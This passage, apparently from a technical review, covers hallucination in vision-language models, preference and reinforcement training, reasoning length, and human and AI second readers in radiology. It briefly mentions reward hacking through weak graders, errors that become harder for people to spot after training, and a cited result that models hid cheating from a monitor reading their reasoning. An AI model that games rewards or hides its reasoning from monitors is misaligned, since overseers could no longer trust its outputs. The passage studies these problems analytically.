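where $\beta$ is now a constant that controls how strongly the model responds to the comparison. At the start both fractions equal one, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred description gains probability relative to the rejected one.

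Small corrections make this training precise. Suppose the rejected description is "a plate, a knife and a fork" and the preferred one is "a plate, a knife and a glass". Only the last word differs, so the terms for the shared words cancel and the loss depends only on "glass" and "fork". If training raises the probability of "glass" from 44% to 60% and lowers that of "fork" from 52% to 36%, the loss falls to 0.66 with $\beta = 0.1$.

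However, the loss depends only on the comparison. Suppose instead that "fork" drops from 52% to 10% and "glass" drops from 44% to 40%. The loss is then lower still, at 0.62, even though the model is less likely to mention the glass than before. Much of the freed probability could go to ending the sentence early, replacing a fabrication with an omission. The same can happen if the people who correct the descriptions mostly delete false claims and rarely add missing objects. Preference training therefore needs the check on coverage as much as the check on fabrications.

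The source of the rejected descriptions also matters. Human corrections are expensive, so Shin tried to train LLaVA-1.5-7B away from its language prior by having it answer questions without the image and using those answers as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell on two of POPE's three versions, and the rate of fabrications in captions did not change significantly. Giving more weight to the words that the prior favoured made no measurable difference, but the average weight was only 1.03 instead of 1, so the experiment hardly tested that idea. A plausible reason for the method's failure is that the model would seldom have given those answers if it had seen the image, so training against them did not address its actual mistakes.

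### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs no preferred description. The model produces several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. *VisPlay* (2025) gives the usual formulas. An answer gets a reward $r$ of 1 if it meets a rule, such as matching the correct count, and 0 otherwise. The training then compares each reward with the others for the same question:

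$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This training therefore works best on questions that the model sometimes gets right. It can make rare correct answers common, but it helps little when the model never perceives the detail.

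A single reward at the end also can't show which step went wrong. Suppose a model miscounts both the plates and the guests at a table, but the two mistakes cancel and it correctly answers that one guest has no plate. The reward then reinforces both miscounts. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes training a separate model to check the claims about the image in each step of the reasoning.

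Pang and colleagues trained three open models with DAPO, a variant of this method that skips questions where all of a model's answers get the same reward. The table shows the models' results on new questions of the same kind and on two outside tests, before and after training. HallusionBench consists of questions about illusions and other misleading images, and the last column gives the share of COCO captions with a fabricated object.

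| Model | New questions of the same kind | HallusionBench | Captions with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.5% → 70.0% | 64.2% → 67.7% | 36.8% → 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.9% → 77.8% | 70.5% → 69.8% | 33.4% → 30.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.7% → 77.3% | 65.0% → 69.3% | 29.6% → 28.8% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 17 points on the kind of question in the training data. On HallusionBench, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.3. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the kind of question the models were trained on. Fabrications in captions fell for all three models, but each drop is small enough to arise by chance in a typical test of 500 captions. The scores also don't show whether the captions still mentioned as many real objects.

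### Fewer errors, but harder to notice

Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the errors that remained after training. Ten participants judged sentences from the original and trained versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, with 100 false ones from each, without knowing which version had written them. They recognized 70% of the original model's false sentences but only 60% of the trained model's, which also took them slightly longer to judge.

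People can catch a smaller share of a model's errors after training simply because training removed more of the obvious ones, without the model having learned to deceive. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors, of which people catch 90%, and 40 subtle ones, of which they catch 40%. People then catch 70 of the 100. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones, people catch 30 of the remaining 50. The detection rate falls from 70% to 60%, but the number of errors people miss also falls, from 30 to 20.

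The results fit this account. Pang and colleagues had 65 volunteers check the claims in their data and sorted the false ones into obvious and elusive. Training cut the model's errors by 58% on questions about obvious falsehoods and by 36% on questions about elusive ones. The lower detection rate still matters because users who stop noticing mistakes may stop checking for them.

To counter this, Pang and colleagues changed the reward so that it penalizes a wrong answer more when people find the error hard to spot. A correct answer still receives a reward of 1, while a wrong one receives a penalty proportional to $w$, the share of volunteers who misjudged the claim. Training adjusts the size of this penalty according to how many such errors the model still makes. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, accuracy on elusive falsehoods rose from 57% with the plain reward to 65%, and people caught 77% of the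 remaining errors. The method is promising, but the study of human readers covered only one model and one prompt.

### What a model can learn from a reward

A model learns whatever raises its reward, so the reward largely determines how sure it must be before making a claim. Kalai and colleagues showed that, for single answers, this threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the points for a right one. The same holds for each claim in a description. If the scoring program only deducts points for false claims, no uncertain claim is worth making, and an empty description gets the best possible score.

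A model rewarded for making true claims can add trivial ones, such as that the table has a surface. A developer can prevent this by rewarding only claims about items on a list of what matters in the photograph, but someone has to make that list. Researchers therefore prefer questions with short, checkable answers, even though training on them covers only a small part of what a description contains.

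These methods don't help if the grader can't see the image well. Suppose a grader judges mainly by plausibility and approves "fork" for nine in ten photographs of laid tables, whether or not they show a fork. The model then gets the same average reward for mentioning a fork whether or not one is there, so it does best by mentioning one every time. This training would strengthen the language prior it was supposed to correct.

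Human graders have a milder form of the same weakness. Participants in Pang and colleagues' study accepted 40% of the trained model's false sentences. Training that rewarded their approval would reinforce those errors. Pang and colleagues cite a related result in which text models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to hide their cheating from it.

Even a perfect grader can only help a model use what its vectors contain, unless the training also changes the encoder. Models like those that Fu and colleagues tested could still improve a lot, because they often failed to use what they had encoded. But if the encoder did not preserve the signs of a faint fracture, rewarding the language model cannot restore them. The model can then only learn to guess, express doubt or leave the fracture out.

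### Longer reasoning

Models rewarded for correct answers also tend to write out their reasoning first, and a long chain of text may make them rely less on the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. The reasoning models consistently did worse on five tests of visual accuracy. Models trained only by reinforcement learning lost less accuracy than those that had first learned to imitate written examples of reasoning.

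Either the length of the reasoning or the training data could explain the differences in this comparison. Among the reasoning models with 7 billion parameters, the two with the shortest reasoning on visual questions (90 and 110 tokens on average) scored 62.3% and 63.3%, and the two with the longest (163 and 188 tokens) scored 55.7% and 59.2%. But the two with the longest reasoning were also the only ones in that group trained to imitate written examples.

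Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the length of reasoning within a single model, by limiting the number of tokens, by adding "Wait" to make it continue, or by shifting its internal vectors towards longer or shorter reasoning. As reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. Accuracy on visual questions was highest with short or moderate reasoning, while mathematical problems benefited from more. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both.

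They attribute the harm to attention, because the reasoning models attended less to the image than the original models did, and less still as the text grew longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports the same difference, and *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) cites two studies that link longer reasoning to lower attention and more fabrication. But attention to the image also falls over the course of ordinary captions, even when the model names objects that are in the image, so lower attention late in a text is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the image.

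*Seeing Through the Chain* also reports that when the reasoning contained no fabrications, the answer almost never contained any either. This suggests that errors enter while the model describes the image in its reasoning, and that checking those early descriptions would help. But the same pattern would appear if some images were easier than others, since an easy image makes both the reasoning and the answer more likely to be right.

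Evidence from leading models doesn't show a general decline. Extra reasoning hardly changed GPT-5's score on Radiology's Last Exam, and a "thinking" version of Gemini 3 Flash led the DO-Bench results. The losses that Liu and colleagues measured in 2025 may therefore be due more to how developers trained those small models than to reasoning itself. Their study found that the type of training data mattered more than the amount for keeping both abilities.

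## Second readers and second looks

A second reader is a person or program that examines the same image to catch the first reader's errors. Adding one leaves the first reader unchanged and works only where the two make different mistakes. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where researchers have compared human and computer second readers for more than twenty years.

### When both readers miss the same thing

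In double reading, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) report in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that European guidelines call for it. If the two disagree, the case may go to arbitration, in which a third radiologist decides or the first two discuss it. A simpler rule is to recall a woman for more tests if either reader flags her mammogram.

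Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. But a faint cancer is hard for everyone to see, so misses tend to coincide. If each reader misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share missed by both is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If two readers each miss 20% of items and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss $0.04 + 0.08 = 12\%$ of items. The second reader then catches 40% of the first reader's misses, compared with 80% if their misses were independent.

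A second reader can also add false alarms. If each reader raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy women and either can recall a woman alone, two independent readers together recall $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of healthy women. The table shows how the pair's performance depends on the recall rule and the correlation between the readers' errors, assuming the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

| Who must raise a flag | Correlation | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
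|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reader | – | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Either of two | 0 | 96% | 19% | 2.63 |
| Either of two | 0.5 | 88% | 14.5% | 2.23 |
| Both | 0 | 64% | 1% | 2.68 |
| Both | 0.5 | 72% | 5.5% | 2.18 |

A second reader clearly improves the separation of cancer from healthy tissue when the two readers' errors are independent. When their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reader mostly shifts the criterion for reporting cancer, which a single reader could do alone. If an equally good and fully independent third reader settled disagreements, the results would be better still, with 89.6% hits and 2.8% false alarms. In practice, the third reader sees the cases the first two disagreed on, which are probably harder than average.

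### Computer marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, was an early attempt to use software as a second reader. The program marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any need further tests.

In 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without marks from a computer program. In 31 of the cases, the woman had received a negative result but was found to have cancer before her next screening. The marks raised the share of readings in which radiologists identified the cancer from 32.2% to 42.1%, but they also raised the recall rate for women without cancer from 16.9% to 23.9%. The radiologists' $d'$ was about 0.5 both with and without the marks, so the marks made them more willing to recall women but no better at choosing whom to recall.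 The marks were a poor guide because the program marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases and put marks on 73 of the 89 negative ones.

Everyday practice showed a similar pattern. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states adopted CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, while sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, an increase that chance could explain. These rates imply a $d'$ of 2.15 before and 2.13 after. For every 1,000 mammograms, radiologists recalled 31 more women and found 0.05 more cancers, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006, summarized by NEJM Clinician, found a smaller rise in recalls at facilities that adopted CAD, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and no change in sensitivity.

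Those early users had little experience with the software and mostly read film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) therefore studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. It compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, using data from registries funded by the US National Cancer Institute.

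| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. The last row suggests that CAD may even cause radiologists to miss cancers, perhaps because they trust the program when it leaves a spot unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. They also advise caution about their own result. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD, which would contain about 230 cancers at the overall rate, and the study was not randomized.

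Lehman and colleagues explain why even a fairly sensitive program might not help. For every 1,000 women, CAD would at best reveal one cancer that the radiologist would otherwise miss. To find it, the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks and still take the one correct mark seriously. People tend to miss rare targets, and a useful mark would be extremely rare.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) became widely used despite weak evidence. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

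The software looked better when researchers compared it with a second human reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial with 31,057 women, most of whose mammograms were read both by one reader with CAD and by two readers without it. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the two readers found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). So one reader with CAD can perform nearly as well as two readers, even if CAD adds little in American practice, where a single radiologist usually decides.

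### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer kind of software in a different role. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The program was Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It sorted the examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, and it also helped the radiologists detect suspicious spots. An earlier report on the trial found that screening with AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

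A program could achieve such a saving by missing cancers, so the study's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Swedish cancer organizations and the Swedish government paid for the study.

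| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that standard. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or an increase of up to 18%.

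The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs some unpacking. With the group sizes that The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives, the published rates imply these counts:

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | 338 | 82 | 420 |
| Double reading (52,872 women) | 262 | 93 | 355 |

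Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Because random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced during follow-up. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and finding those early may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish these cases.

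Even so, the result is much better than CAD's record, because the trial detected more cancers with less work and no change in specificity. Several factors likely explain the difference. The software is a generation newer. Unlike CAD, it also decided where a second human reader would be most useful, which a program can do well even if its individual marks are often wrong. Swedish radiologists also started from a much stricter criterion than American ones, with about 1.5% false alarms instead of 8% to 9%. Because the trial tested sorting and marking together, it can't show how much each contributed.

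### Different readers, different misses

MASAI doesn't show how often the program and the radiologists would have missed the same cancers. A study at Northwell Health, a US hospital system, comes closer to measuring this. Radiologists and a program from the Israeli company Aidoc separately read 3,856 scans for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, and the radiologists could not see the program's results. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), the program found 55 cases that the radiologists had not reported. The published sensitivities (71.8% for the radiologists and 84.6% for the program) imply the rest:

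| | Program found it | Program missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found it | 110 | 30 |
| Radiologists missed it | 55 | 0 |

The zero comes from how the cases were counted. The total of 195 includes only aneurysms that at least one of the two found, so any that both missed are absent from the data. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about $30 \times 55 / 110 = 15$, and the radiologists' sensitivity would be 67% instead of 71.8%. If some aneurysms are hard for both, the number missed by both is higher.

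The radiologists could have gained at most the 55 cases. To benefit, they would have had to accept the program's correct flags and reject its roughly 46 false ones, which is far easier than picking one good mark out of thousands.

### Asking another model, or the same one again

The easiest way to get a second reading from a vision-language model is to ask the same model again, but it mostly repeats its errors. When Byun and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B each medical question 20 times, it was right 65% of the time, but its answers to a question agreed 95% of the time on average. A new answer would differ from the usual one for about 5% of questions, while the usual one was wrong for about 35%. Even if every changed answer replaced a wrong one, asking again would expose only about one error in seven.

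Asking "Are you sure?" may produce more changed answers, but it also puts pressure on the model. Models that give way to a user's false claims may also abandon correct answers when questioned this way, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

A different model should make somewhat different mistakes, but models learn from similar text and images and can acquire the same expectations. Agreement between them is therefore least reassuring when the picture is unusual. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests with altered pictures, 77% of the errors gave the usual number of parts. If two such models both miscount the wheels of a six-wheeled car, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, both will answer "four" about $0.77^2 = 59\%$ of the time.

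In tests by Asadi and colleagues with the images withheld, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro all answered the same 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM wrong, or 26%. Based on their individual error rates, all three would be expected to miss only 16% to 20% of the questions if their errors were independent. The overlap could be larger or smaller when the models have the images.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 text models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who uses the best available model to check the second best may therefore catch fewer errors than the models' separate scores suggest. The developer would learn more by testing how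 often the checker is right on images the first model gets wrong.

### Checking one claim at a time

A checker can also go through a description and verify each claim separately. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is an early method of this kind. It works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the main objects in the description.
2. It writes questions about them, such as how many there are and what colour they are.
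3. An object detector looks for the objects, and a second vision-language model answers the questions about their attributes.
4. The program turns the results into a list of statements about the image.
5. The language model rewrites the description to agree with that list.

On random POPE questions, Woodpecker raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 54.7% to 85.3% and mPLUG-Owl's from 62.0% to 86.3%. The gap between the two models narrowed from about seven points to one, which suggests that the detector was effectively determining the final answers, whichever model had answered first. COCO-style objects also suit a detector well, but no standard detector covers every detail that a long description may mention.

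A checker helps less when it tends to make the same errors as the model. Suppose a description makes eight true claims and two false ones, and the checker wrongly deletes 10% of the true claims. If it catches 70% of the false claims, the corrected text has on average 7.2 true claims and 0.6 false ones, so the share of false claims falls from 20% to 8%. If it shares the model's expectations and catches only 30%, 1.4 false claims remain on average, and the share falls only to 16%. In both cases, the reader loses an average of 0.8 true claims.

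Some checkers barely use the image, such as the detectors that rely mostly on how late an object appears in the caption. They can flag risky claims, but they don't provide a second reading of the image.

Checking a description's claims can't reveal omissions, because a missing finding produces no claim to check. To catch omissions, the checker has to search the image itself, ideally before reading the description.

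### Enlarging part of the image

A second look can supply information that the first lacked. Suppose a photograph is 4,032 pixels wide and shows a fork 540 pixels long. If the software shrinks the whole photograph to 448 pixels wide, the fork becomes 60 pixels long, or about two visual tokens. If the software instead crops a region 1,344 pixels wide around the plate and shrinks that to 448 pixels, the fork is 180 pixels long and covers nine times as many tokens. The software has to crop from the original photograph, because enlarging the shrunken copy would not restore lost detail.

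The model's own attention can help choose the region. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found that models often attended to the right place even when they answered wrongly. The researchers automatically cropped that place and gave the model the crop along with the full image. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42% to 62% on V\*, a test about small details in large photographs, without additional training. Accuracy hardly changed on GQA, whose questions seldom depend on tiny details. These results are consistent with the crop helping by restoring detail.

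A closer look may give a model more detail, and it may also help the model use what it has already registered. In an experiment by Veikherman and colleagues, increasing a model's attention to an object corrected some errors, even though it added no pixels.

Cropping can also cause false reports, as it did when radiologists viewed chest films in sections. Each extra crop adds another chance of a false report, just as a second reader does when either reader can raise a flag. If a model examines 16 crops and has a 2% chance of inventing a given object in each, the chance of at least one false report is $1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$, if the errors are independent. It is safer to use a crop to check a particular doubt and to keep the full image available for context.

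### When the second reader has seen the first answer

In many uses, a model writes a draft and a person checks it. This differs from double reading because the person knows the model's answer. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily is called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to mammograms with the help of what they described as an AI system. The researchers had chosen the system's suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

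| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

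Given that 30% of the suggestions were wrong, these rates imply a correlation between the system's errors and the radiologists' final errors of about 0.56 for the inexperienced group and 0.37 for the very experienced one. Some of this correlation might exist without any bias, if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read. But the radiologists were looking at images that contradicted the wrong suggestions, and a second reader is only useful if such a contradiction changes the outcome.

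Review works better if the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the model's draft. If both then make the same error, it is because the image is hard, not because the reviewer copied the model's answer. Judging first loses most of the time the draft is supposed to save, so a clinic might do it only for a random sample or for cases where an error would be serious.

### AI-drafted radiology reports

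Studies have found that model-drafted reports clearly save time, but their effect on accuracy is less certain. In one study, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from AIRead, a model made by Soombit.ai. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study* reports that the drafts cut the average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that sensitivity for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, rose from 77.7% to 87.4%. As with CAD, some of this gain may have come from radiologists being more willing to call a finding abnormal.

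Another way to judge drafts is to ask radiologists whether they would accept them. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven chest specialists found more than 85% of a South Korean model's reports acceptable, about the same share as for reports by radiologists. The drafts are therefore good enough to pass review, but Dratsch and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that drafts that pass are correct.

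AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that radiologists in routine practice documented their findings 15.5% more efficiently with a model's drafts, and that a peer review of 800 examinations found no difference in clinical accuracy. But a review of that size would miss fairly large differences. If reviewers found errors in 5% of the reports in each of two groups of 400, the 95% interval for the difference would extend three percentage points in either direction. Smaller experiments have even less chance of detecting rare errors. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used a careful design in which different readers reported each scan with and without a simulated draft, but it had only three readers and 20 scans.

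The largest comparison so far concerns First Read, Aidoc's system for drafting reports. The program makes a first pass, and the radiologist reviews and changes the result, as the company explained to MedTech Dive. The US Food and Drug Administration granted it a "breakthrough device" designation in June 2026, according to Aidoc (2026), but the system is still investigational. On November 30, 2026, Aidoc released preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialists rated the reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives these figures:

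| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc describes the reductions in discrepancies as 45% and 31%, which amount to 20 fewer per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. With this many cases, the reductions are unlikely to be due to chance unless one of the groups was very small.

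Blinding keeps the reviewers from favouring reports because they come from First Read, but it doesn't make the two groups of reports comparable. For that, similar radiologists would have to read similar cases with and without the drafts. The study also measures agreement with another radiologist, not with a biopsy or the later course of the illness. The reviewers were second readers who had seen the first report, so its fluency might lead them to overlook a finding its author had missed. The results are promising, but the product's maker released them, and a randomized trial with an independent reference standard would be a much stronger test.

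Hospitals will also need to monitor such systems after they introduce them. *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026) is an interview with Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, who reports efficiency gains of 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports. She proposes that language models compare the AI's output with the final reports and that radiologists then review a sample of both the matches and the mismatches. The sample must include matches because, if a radiologist accepts a false finding from a draft, the draft and the final report agree, and a program that looks only for disagreements will never flag the error. A radiologist who reviews the sampled cases without seeing either text has the best chance of noticing it.
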